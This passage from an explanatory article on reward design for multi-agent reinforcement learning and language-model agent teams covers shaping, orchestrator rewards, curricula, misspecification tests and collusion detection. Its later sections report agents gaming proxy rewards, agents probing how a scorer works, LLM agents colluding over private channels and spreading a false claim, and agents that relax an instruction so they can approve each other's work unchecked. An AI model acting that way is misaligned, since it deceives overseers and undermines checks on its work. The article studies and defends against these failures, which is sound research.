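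In the last row of the table, a robot that picks up an item just before time runs out keeps the reward of 5, although the item never reaches the nest. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which deducts 5 from a robot that is still holding an item.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot receives a reward of 4.95 for picking up the item, −0.05 for each further step carrying it, and −5 for putting it down. Discounted to the moment of the pick-up, these rewards add up to exactly zero however long the robot carries the item.

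### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, so it doesn't help the designer choose a useful one. Ng and colleagues suggest basing it on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached. For the pursuit problem, the potential could rise by a fixed amount for each blocked side of the prey. The team would be rewarded only for changes in the potential, so holding three sides for a minute would earn no more than holding them for a moment. This avoids the earlier difficulty with scoring partial progress.

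The size of the potential still needs some thought. Suppose a capture is worth 1 point and the prey reappears far away in the same step. When the last hunter closes in, the number of blocked sides drops from three to zero. If each blocked side adds 1 to the potential, the team gains 1 for the capture and loses 3, so the capture step has a reward of −2. The total for the whole hunt is still 1 and the best policy is unchanged, but a learner that hasn't yet connected the capture with the earlier gains will treat it as a loss. If each side adds 0.25 instead, the same step has a reward of 0.25.

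Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives potential-based rewards and starts its value estimates at zero, as is usual. The other receives no such rewards and starts its estimates at the potentials. Wiewiora proves that both make the same updates and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically. The shaping reward therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable, and experience can correct it.

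Potential-based shaping helps only as much as the guess behind it is informative. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found that it made learning only marginally faster but was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards. This fits the formula, since doubling a potential doubles both the gains and the penalties that cancel them.

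### Which equilibrium the group learns

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers a single agent, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to groups in 2011. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) summarises the extended result: potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of the underlying game.

This is because the same cancellation makes each agent's shaping rewards add up to a constant, whatever any agent does. A change of strategy therefore benefits an agent with shaping exactly when it would have without shaping. This holds even if different agents have different potentials.

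Shaping also preserves a game's bad equilibria, but it can affect which equilibrium a group learns. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the large prey earns 4 if the partner does too and 0 if not, while two hunters who both go after small prey earn 1 each. Suppose the hunters must first walk to the large prey's territory or the small prey's, and the designer gives the large prey's territory a potential of 5. According to Wiewiora's result, each hunter then behaves as if it had started with an estimate of 5 for hunting there.

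Now suppose the algorithm moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the result of each hunt. A failed hunt lowers it from 5 to 4.5, the next lowers it to 4.05, and it takes 16 failures to bring it below 1. Two hunters who both keep returning for that long will probably meet. Once they do, joining earns 4 and neither gains by leaving. If the designer had given the potential to the small prey's territory instead, the theorem would hold just as well, but the hunters would be more likely to settle on hunting alone. (The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not experimental results.)

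Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, tested shaping in KeepAway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Their three schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on specific roles. When several agents learned at once, shaping could shorten learning and change how well the group eventually played. A misleading potential could do lasting harm to a team, whereas a single agent that learned for long enough should reach the same final performance whatever the potential.

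### Event rewards in three team games

Many widely used environments use shaping rewards without this protection. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the aim is to defeat an enemy army. By default, agents earn rewards for damage to enemy units and for each unit killed, with a bonus for winning. An alternative setting rewards only the result of the battle.

Rewarding damage makes sense because an army can't win without inflicting it, and an untrained team will do some by accident. But a team can earn much of the reward and still lose. If damaged units can recover, the reward could even favour wounding the same enemy repeatedly over killing it. Researchers therefore usually compare methods by the share of battles won rather than by the shaping reward.

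At the other extreme, Urgun and Gungor describe a version of Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, in which both agents receive 20 points when either delivers a finished soup, and nothing for the steps before that. A soup requires a sequence of actions involving ingredients, a pot and a serving counter. Some kitchen layouts separate the agents from things they need, so they have to pass items to each other. Each agent can move in four directions, stay still or interact with an object, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

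Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) let the rewards change as agents learned to play capture the flag. A team scores by taking the opponents' flag back to its own base, and the game registers other events along the way, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own internal reward for every type of event. An inner process trained each agent to earn more internal reward. An outer process compared how often the agents won and replaced the weaker agents' settings with slightly altered copies of the stronger agents' settings.

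This arrangement limits the damage a bad shaping reward can do. An agent rewarded too highly for picking up the flag might learn to pick it up and drop it repeatedly, but it would lose matches and its settings would disappear from the population. The designer doesn't have to choose the reward amounts in advance, but has to train many agents instead of one.

### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

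Teams of language models have intermediate steps too. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained a language model as an orchestrator, which can either do a task itself or create sub-agents and give them parts of it. Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, partly because it is hard to tell from a right or wrong final answer which sub-agent did its job well.

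The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks.
- $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the success and quality of the final result.

The Kimi Team added the first part to prevent what they call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns that delegating could help. But rewarding the creation of sub-agents can cause a different failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to discourage this. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training, so that eventually only the result is rewarded.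 In a shorter announcement, Kimi calls this "staged reward shaping".

An invented example shows why the fading matters. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 point, creating sub-agents adds a bonus of 0.3, and having them all finish adds another 0.2. Early in training, the orchestrator solves 60 per cent of tasks on its own but only 50 per cent when it divides the work, because it hasn't yet learned to divide it well. Later, dividing the work raises success to 80 per cent.

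| Strategy | Early, with both bonuses | Late, with no bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Work alone and create sub-agents that don't finish | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Work alone and give sub-agents trivial tasks | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Divide the real work | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The bonus for finishing makes real division of the work score higher than creating sub-agents that never finish, but not higher than giving sub-agents trivial tasks. Fading out the bonuses removes the reward for both tricks. But if the bonuses disappeared too early, while real division still succeeded only 50 per cent of the time, working alone would again be the best strategy, and the orchestrator could return to serial collapse.

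These bonuses aren't potential-based, because the orchestrator never has to give them back. While they last, they can change which strategy is best. That can be useful at first, when the designer wants the orchestrator to practise something that wouldn't yet earn reward without them, but it is also why they have to be removed.

### Counting the steps that take time

The Kimi Team also changed how they measured the length of a run. A limit on total steps gives no credit for doing several things at once, so they limited critical steps instead:

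$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

In each stage $t$, the formula counts the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. The other sub-agents' steps don't count, because they happen while the slowest one is still working.

Suppose a task requires three searches, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The orchestrator needs one step to assign them and one to write the answer.

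| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does every search itself | 63 | 63 |
| Three sub-agents do one search each | 1 + 40 + 1 = 42 | 64 |
| The same, plus ten sub-agents that do one useless step each | 42 | 74 |
| The longest search is split into two of 20 steps | 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 | 64 |

Creating useless sub-agents brings no advantage under the limit because they don't shorten the run. The measure encourages a balanced division of the work, but it doesn't penalise wasted computation that finishes before the slowest sub-agent does, because that computation doesn't lengthen the run.

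### What the published account leaves open

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes the first part of Kimi's reward as a reward for speed-up over working serially, but the technical report calls it an "instantiation reward" and describes it as an incentive to create sub-agents. The technical report's description fits the rest of the design better. If the orchestrator earned the reward only for speed-up, it would earn nothing for creating useless sub-agents, and there would be less need for another term to discourage them.

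Zhang considers Kimi's orchestrator the clearest public example of a trained one, but notes that the company hasn't published the fading schedule or enough comparisons for others to reproduce the method. So outsiders can't check how much each part of the reward contributes.

The published results don't settle it either. The Kimi Team report that in broad searches, the trained system worked up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised a measure of accuracy from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of adding the bonuses to training. The designers also made many of the training tasks too long for one agent to finish within its limits, which favoured delegation. An orchestrator trained on such tasks might have learned to delegate even if it had been rewarded only for the final result.

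Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, where they trained a small language model to assign subtasks to other models and tools. The model gets up to 1 point each for a correct answer, the right output format, diversity and economy. Half of the diversity point is for making at least 1.25 calls per round on average, and the other half is for using at least three different tools. The paper doesn't describe any fading.

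An advantage of rewarding only the reaching of a threshold is that extra calls beyond it add nothing to the score. But the weights let some wrong answers score as high as correct ones. Only a correct answer can get the highest score, but a wrong answer with full marks for format, diversity and economy gets 3 points, the same as a correct answer from an orchestrator that made no parallel calls and used only one or two tools.

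When Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning without first training the model on good examples, it stopped using tools and went back to answering directly, even though the reward favoured parallel calls. Most of its early calls had failed because they were badly formatted. A bonus for delegating evidently does little for a model that can't yet delegate successfully. When they first trained the model on 4,470 successful runs, reinforcement learning worked, and average accuracy over eight sets of test questions rose from 63.4 to 70.5 per cent. Forcing the finished system to make its calls one at a time lowered accuracy to 66.5 per cent. This suggests that parallel calls help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding them.

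### Rewards written by a language model

In Zhang's survey, every method that combined several rewards had weights that people had set by hand. Urgun and Gungor tried to automate more of the process for Overcooked. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and a list of what the simulator can measure, and writes four programs that calculate shaping rewards.
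2. Another program checks that each one runs, always gives the same output for the same input, and keeps its rewards within fixed limits.
3. For each program that passes, a new pair of agents trains for a short period on the soup reward plus the shaping reward.
4. The researchers rank the programs by the soup reward alone.
5. The language model sees the results and writes four more programs.

Besides the scores, the language model receives measures of how unevenly each program divided rewards between the two agents, how closely their rewards rose and fell together, and how strongly their actions depended on each other. These measures help it revise the programs but don't affect the ranking.

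The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Soup reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.65 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

(The paper prints 0.15 for the first result in Coordination Ring. The average return there was 13, which at 20 points a soup is 0.65, and that figure also matches the nearly twelvefold gain mentioned in the text.)

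The largest relative gains came in the two kitchens where the agents most often blocked each other or had to wait. In Coordination Ring, a circular corridor, agents trained on the soup reward alone hardly learned. In Forced Coordination, where one agent has to hand ingredients to the other, later programs also divided the shaping reward more evenly. That makes sense if both agents need guidance to learn their halves of a handover, but the experiment doesn't show that the more even division caused the improvement.

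Ranking the programs by soups delivered protects against the soccer failure. If a program gave too large a reward for picking up onions, its agents might do nothing else, but they would deliver few soups and the program would rank low. The outer process in capture the flag provides the same safeguard. The protection is incomplete because each candidate trains for only 21 iterations. A program that speeds up early learning could win even if longer training would lead its agents to exploit its rewards.

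Some of the gains in the table may be luck, because the winning programs were picked from up to eight candidates. Urgun and Gungor report variation between test episodes, but not between repeated training runs. They also compared their programs only with the soup reward, not with shaping rewards written by a person. Their results therefore show that a language model can write something much better than no shaping, but not that it can replace a good designer.

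### Making the event easier instead

A curriculum helps an untrained team without rewarding intermediate steps. The agents start with an easier version of the task and move on to harder ones, so they can earn the event reward from the beginning. The rovers described earlier that practised with a lower threshold or on a smaller map followed such curricula.

De Souza and colleagues did the same with the capture radius, the distance at which a capture counts, starting with a large radius and gradually reducing it. Teams of three trained this way caught the evader almost every time after 1.5 million training steps, while teams trained without the curriculum averaged below 80 per cent even after 4 million, with more varied results. They also tried making the task easier by changing the pursuers' speed, but the pursuers then mostly learned to follow the evader and had more trouble discovering better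 tactics later. An easier task should therefore require the same behaviour as the real one.

*CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates the easier tasks automatically. In its experiments, a team earns 1 point if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In one task, four agents must cover four landmarks, and in another, two agents must push two balls to their targets. Training starts with goals close to the agents. After each round, the program measures how often the team succeeds at a sample of the tasks and estimates the team's success rate at similar ones. It then creates new tasks by combining and altering existing ones.

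The program can change each agent's part of a task separately. If one agent has learned to reach distant landmarks and another hasn't, a new task can move the first agent's goal further away and leave the second agent's where it is. The program also brings back some old tasks in each round, usually 20 to 40 per cent of the total, so that the team doesn't forget what it has learned.

Lin and colleagues want the program to favour tasks that the team completes about half the time. Rewards vary most on these tasks. A reward of 0 or 1 that a team earns with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50 per cent but less than 0.05 at 5 or 95 per cent. When nearly every attempt has the same result, an algorithm can learn little from comparing them. For a similar reason, Yuan and colleagues discarded questions that a model always or never answered correctly.

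The formula printed in the paper does the opposite, however. For a success rate of $r$, it gives a task a fitness of

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|r-0.5|}}$$

which is lowest, at 0.5, when the team succeeds half the time, and highest, at about 0.73, when it always or never succeeds. Either the formula contains a sign error or the program prefers low values. Anyone who copied it and selected the highest values would get a curriculum made up of tasks that are either trivial or impossible.

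The table compares training directly on the full task, VACL (the strongest earlier curriculum method in most of the tests), and Lin and colleagues' method. Each success rate is an average over three runs.

| Task | Full task only | VACL | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover four landmarks | Below 1% | 90% | 99% |
| Cover four landmarks, harder version | Below 1% | 91% | 95% |
| Push two balls to targets | 2% | 90% | 96% |
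| Use a ramp | Below 1% | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| Lock and return | Below 1% | 95.4% | 99.1% |

Most of the gain came from using a good curriculum, since VACL already raised success rates from near zero to at least 90 per cent. But POET, another method that generates its own tasks, stayed below 1 per cent on the last two tasks and reached only 10 per cent on the harder landmark task.

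## Testing a scoring rule before and after training

Shaping rewards and curricula help a team earn more points, whether or not the points measure what the designer wants. A designer can test the scoring rule before training and again afterwards. The early tests need little computation and can catch flaws that would otherwise appear only after a full training run.

### Working backwards from the end

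The loop check described earlier finds points that a group can collect repeatedly, but it misses flaws that give points only once, such as a reward for failing at the right moment. To find these, the designer can solve a small version of the task completely. Two agents with five actions each can play out four steps in $5^8$, or 390,625, ways, and a program can score every one of them. This is impossible for eight agents and 500 steps, where the number of ways has almost 2,800 digits.

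Working backwards is often quicker. The designer lists the ways a run can end and what each is worth, then goes back one move and asks what each side would choose. A football match from January 1994 shows what this can reveal.

Barbados and Grenada met in qualifying for the Caribbean Cup. Drawn matches went to extra time, where the first goal ended the match and counted as two. Barbados had to win by at least two goals to advance instead of Grenada. Part of Grenada's advantage came from the same rule, because a single extra-time goal had given it a 2–0 win over Puerto Rico.

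Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. The table shows what effect one more goal would have had at 2–1 and at 2–2.

| Before full time | With Barbados leading 2–1 | With the score at 2–2 |
|---|---|---|
| No more goals | Grenada goes through | Extra time |
| A goal in Grenada's net | 3–1, Barbados goes through | 3–2, Grenada goes through |
| A goal in Barbados's net | 2–2, extra time | 2–3, Grenada goes through |

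At 2–1, Barbados gained nothing by defending its lead. It could try to score a third goal, or it could score an own goal to force extra time, where one goal would make the score 4–2. Barbados had scored twice in 87 minutes. At that rate, it had about a 7 per cent chance of scoring in the last three minutes, but about a 43 per cent chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. These rough estimates use only the match's three goals and count a goalless extra time as a failure for Barbados. The own goal was so the better choice if Barbados had at least a one-in-six chance of keeping the score at 2–2 until full time.

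In the 87th minute, a Barbados defender scored the own goal. A goal in either net would now put Grenada through, because it could lose by one and still qualify. Its players spent the last three minutes trying to score at both ends while Barbados defended both. Barbados kept the score level, then scored in extra time and won 4–2. FIFA, football's governing body, cleared Barbados of wrongdoing, and the organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament. The economist Liam Lenten uses the match to explain perverse incentives in a video for The Conversation.

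The fault is easy to see once the designer writes down what each result at full time was worth to Barbados.

| Result at full time | Chance of going through |
|---|---|
| Win by two or more | 100% |
| Win by one | 0% |
| Draw | About 43% |
| Defeat | 0% |

A better result should never be worth less than a worse one, but under the double-goal rule a draw is worth more than a narrow win. A designer can test an event score the same way, by ranking the possible endings by how well they serve the intended objective and checking that the score ranks them in the same order. Watching ordinary matches might not have exposed the problem, because the rule did harm only when a team led by exactly one goal, needed to win by two and was running out of time.

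### Policies that should score badly

The designer can also run a few simple policies on the full task. An idle policy shows how much reward a team gets for doing nothing, and a random policy shows what a team can score by chance. In the key-sharing task described earlier, the comparison with random agents showed that training had made teams worse at opening both doors.

Neither baseline will reveal a flaw that takes deliberate effort to exploit. To find one, the designer needs perverse policies, which pursue points in ways that don't serve the rule's purpose. They might delay an event, undo it, block a teammate or stop the episode from ending. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a hide-and-seek game in which hiders learned to run away endlessly because nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. In their own version of the Atari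 game Riverraid, which rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Suppose a designer wants robots to stay active until the end of a 200-step run and therefore counts deliveries double in the last 50 steps. A trip takes 20 steps. A robot can also leave items in a pile beside the nest and later move each one inside in 2 steps.

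| Policy | Items delivered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver every item at once | 10 | 13 |
| Pile up items and deliver only from step 151 | 9 | 18 |

The robot in the last row has seven items in the pile by step 140. It delivers an eighth directly at step 160, empties the pile by step 174 and has time for one more trip. A robot that delays delivers fewer items but earns 5 more points. A random policy would rarely deliver anything, so the designer could not have spotted this problem from its low score.

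### A second measure after training

After training a team, the designer needs a measure of the intended objective that the training did not use. If the training reward keeps rising while this measure falls, higher reward no longer means better performance on the objective. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether this mismatch gets worse as agents become more capable. Their agents are small and old by current standards, but the test design is still useful.

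They call the training reward the proxy reward and the measure of the intended objective the true reward. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments, in which agents controlled traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient or played Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights, while others replaced an aim with something similar, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One measured speed only near a junction.

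The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly as the agents switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. In a hypothetical example, one car merges with 19 others and all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If that car stops instead and the others drive at 22, the average speed rises to 20.9. But if the stopped car takes five minutes to cover a kilometre, the average journey time over that distance rises from 50 seconds to about 58.

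Apart from the effect of network size, true reward also fell when the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer or let a traffic agent control acceleration more precisely.

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward would have given little warning that the proxy was flawed. The two were positively correlated in every environment the researchers checked except the merging task with average speed, yet training on the proxy could still lower the true reward. Four of the nine flawed proxies did not lower it. In the Riverraid task that discouraged shooting, for example, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game.

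The abrupt drops mean a rule that works with a small network may fail with a larger one, so the designer should repeat the test whenever the agents become more capable. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing a policy's choices with those of one that people had judged acceptable. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. One gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the epidemic task, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

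### Measuring the group as well as the score

Each of those experiments trained a single policy. With a group, the designer also needs to know who did what, because two teams of four robots could both make 40 deliveries but divide the work differently. In Wolfpack, the average number of wolves at each capture indicated how much the wolves hunted together.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries by each robot | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 0, 0 |
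| Role diversity | 0 | 1 |
| Inequality of deliveries | 0 | 0.5 |
| Time spent idle | 10% | 50% |

Role diversity here is the social entropy defined earlier, and inequality is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure in economics. If robot $i$ makes $x_i$ deliveries and there are $n$ robots, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

For four robots, the Gini coefficient of deliveries ranges from 0, when they all deliver equally, to 0.75, when one robot makes every delivery. It can also measure inequality in rewards, but it is always 0 when all agents receive the same shared reward. The designer must then use deliveries or another record of individual contributions. Under an individual reward, high inequality may mean that some agents are keeping others from scoring, as players in Gathering did with their beams.

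None of these numbers is good or bad by itself. The two inactive robots in team B could be free riders, or they could be staying out of a narrow tunnel. The designer can remove them and run the two active robots again. If the pair still makes 40 deliveries, the team didn't need the inactive robots. If it makes fewer, they were helping somehow, and if it makes more, they were getting in the way.

Idle time tells a designer less about language models, because a sub-agent can be busy without being useful. The 2026 *SwarmBench*, which tests orchestrators, therefore reports two figures. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counted over the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is meant to show how much time this saves:

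$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{time of all model calls} + \text{time of all tool calls}}{\text{actual time from start to finish}}$$

Among ten orchestrators, running more sub-agents at once didn't guarantee a higher gain. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate.

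The gain also has a weakness. Suppose three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 seconds, and the orchestrator spends another 10 seconds working alone. Then suppose seven more sub-agents are added that only repeat the 40-second job.

| Sub-agents | Parallelism rate | Parallelism gain | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 useful | 1.5 | 1.4 | 50 seconds |
| 3 useful, 7 duplicates | 8.5 | 7.0 | 50 seconds |

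The duplicates make the gain five times as high without saving any time, because the formula counts their work as work the team would otherwise have had to do in sequence. (This is a calculation from the formula, not a reported result.) An orchestrator trained to raise the gain could learn to duplicate work. Comparing the team's actual time and cost with those of a single agent avoids the problem.

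*SwarmBench* compares a team with a single agent that could spend as much. On a long-text writing task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.19 working alone, 31.25 working alone with a team's budget, and 40.50 leading a team. Extra spending therefore explains only part of the team's advantage. Another part may come from the sub-agents, since the orchestrator could choose among six models.

A designer can also count intermediate steps without rewarding them. In the benchmark's Treasure Hunt, scouts find keys and open chests, and carriers bring the chests back to base. Only delivered chests earn points, but the program also records how many chests the team opened, how much of the map it explored and how many actions failed. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, earned 10.33 per cent of the available points, or about 62 of the 600 on each map, which is less than the least valuable chest is worth. If a team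 with a score like this had opened most of the chests, the designer would look for a problem with the carriers, whereas if it had opened none, the problem would lie with the scouts or their instructions.

### Failures that need several agents

Some failures can't occur with one agent, so testing an agent alone won't reveal them. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. He describes five kinds and illustrates them with toy models. The models are arguments rather than experimental results, but each suggests something to check in an event score.

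In accidental steering, the agents' separate actions add up to a result that they didn't foresee. One of Manheim's models gives every agent the same goal, where $x_i$ is the amount that agent $i$ contributes, $a$ is a constant and $T$ is a limit:

$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Each agent sees only its own count $x_i$ and tries to raise it. Suppose four boats fish from one stock with a limit of 10. If each catches 2, the total of 8 is safe. If each catches 3, every boat's count improves, but the total of 12 makes the stock collapse. Rewarding events carries this risk whenever agents share a limited supply or a narrow passage, so a designer should test the rule with the full team and then with a few extra agents.

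Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals obstruct each other. In Manheim's example, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then use their remaining money to exploit it. If two agents start with 10 units each, they split the resource equally whether both bid 2 or both bid 6, but the higher bids leave each with 4 units instead of 8. Robots that race for the same item waste effort in a similar way. The event score won't show this waste, but the number of steps or the energy used per delivery will.

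Adversarial optimisation means exploiting a weakness in how another agent makes decisions. Agents with a fully shared reward have little reason to do this. But if the rule rewards only the hunter that completes a capture, a hunter could learn that its partner always moves in early, and wait to complete the capture itself. Testing each agent with unfamiliar partners would show whether its success depends on its usual partner's habits.

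Agents can also mislead each other by inventing evidence (spoofing) or hiding it (filtering). If a program checks the squares around the prey, a hunter can't fake a capture with a message, but it could still send its teammates to the wrong place. The danger is greater when the program relies on agents to report their own completions, because false reports would then raise the score directly.

The last kind, goal co-option, occurs when one agent controls a system that another relies on and changes its reward, data or output. Agents can do this to an event score only if they can access the scoring program or its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

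Manheim notes that most of his examples involve two parties and that larger groups may fail in other ways. For example, a few members of a team might work together at the expense of the rest.

### Finding collusion in actions

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, look for this kind of collusion among language-model agents. The agents discuss a joint task, such as scheduling meetings, sharing out software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and then each agent chooses its actions. Because the program knows the reward for every combination of choices, it can work out what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently. An agent's regret is the reward it missed:

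$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's choice, $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's choices, and $r_i$ is the part of the team's reward credited to agent $i$. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected group. If two suspected agents have regrets of 0 and 1 and their teammates have regrets of 3 and 4, the advantage is $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$.

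The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all messages were public. They also had another language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They did this for 19 models, with and without an instruction telling the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction | Instruction to favour the pair |
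|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Without the instruction, message ratings would have flagged only two models, while actions changed in the pair's favour in 11. But 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for 15 is about 1 per cent. (This calculation ignores the size of each change, which the researchers test separately.)

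A private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, so its members may simply plan better. In one published message from a pair without the instruction, an agent says which job it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

A designer who reads only the messages can also overestimate the harm. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". In another experiment, several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. Belief in the claim generally spread as more agents repeated it, but the team's reward changed less.

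The method requires knowing which agents might belong to the coalition, and it works on tasks in which each agent acts once. In a long hunt, a program would have to estimate how the rest of the run would have gone after a different choice. Even so, the hospital experiments suggest looking first at groups that include the agent in charge of shared resources, because they achieved their aims more reliably than groups without it.

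### Rewarding evidence instead of the verdict

Agents may start to cover for each other over a longer task without a plan or a private channel. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a game in which two language-model agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. Their instructions allow them to accept only if they have received the other agent's complete work log. But the agents can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a log typically has at least 3,000, so they should always reject.

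The feedback afterwards depends only on whether the work was correct. A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points, and about 87 per cent of the work is correct. An agent without the log therefore expects

$$10 \times 0.87 = 8.7 \text{ for accepting} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.13 = 1.3 \text{ for rejecting.}$$

A designer can find that the feedback favours breaking the instruction by scoring an "accept everything" policy. The agents learned this from experience. In the first episode with Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent accepted without the log. The feedback kept marking their rejections as wrong, and they wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule. Over ten episodes, both agents accepted 65.0 per cent of the time.

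An extra penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile remedy. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it isn't, while rejecting earns −1 and 1. If the work is correct with probability $p$, rejecting without the log is better only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The more reliable the agents become at their own tasks, the larger the penalty $\lambda$ must be to keep them from approving each other's work unchecked. It must be above about 11 when the agents are 87 per cent reliable, and above 36 when they are 95 per cent reliable.

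Luo and colleagues instead reward a verdict according to the evidence behind it.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | 1 | 1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking whether at least 99 per cent of them appear exactly in the messages. The agents still see the original feedback during the game, and only the reward used to update the model changes. Messages and private notes share credit for the verdicts they influence. The steps an agent takes on its own task earn 1 if it solves the task and −1 if it doesn't.

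The researchers trained the model on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved, with and without the message limit | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The reward for an agent's own task helped preserve its ability to do the work. After four of the twelve training updates, a version without this reward solved 80.8 per cent of tasks, while the full method solved 86.7 per cent. When a trained agent worked with an untrained partner, it still accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts.

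An agent could score 0 per cent for accepting without the log by rejecting everything, so the researchers also ran the game with enough room to send the log. Once a complete log arrived, trained agents accepted 92.3 per cent of the time and untrained ones 92.0 per cent, so training hadn't simply taught them to reject. But the improvement was smaller in this version, where acceptances without a verified log fell from 47.5 to 33.0 per cent of verdicts. In most of the remaining cases, the log had arrived nearly complete or in a slightly different format that the strict check didn't recognise. A designer who rewards evidence therefore has to test the program that checks it as well as the agents.

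The same check supplied both the training reward and the main results, so it isn't an independent measure. Acceptances of faulty work, a more independent measure, fell from 9.8 to 4.0 per cent of all verdicts across both versions of the game.

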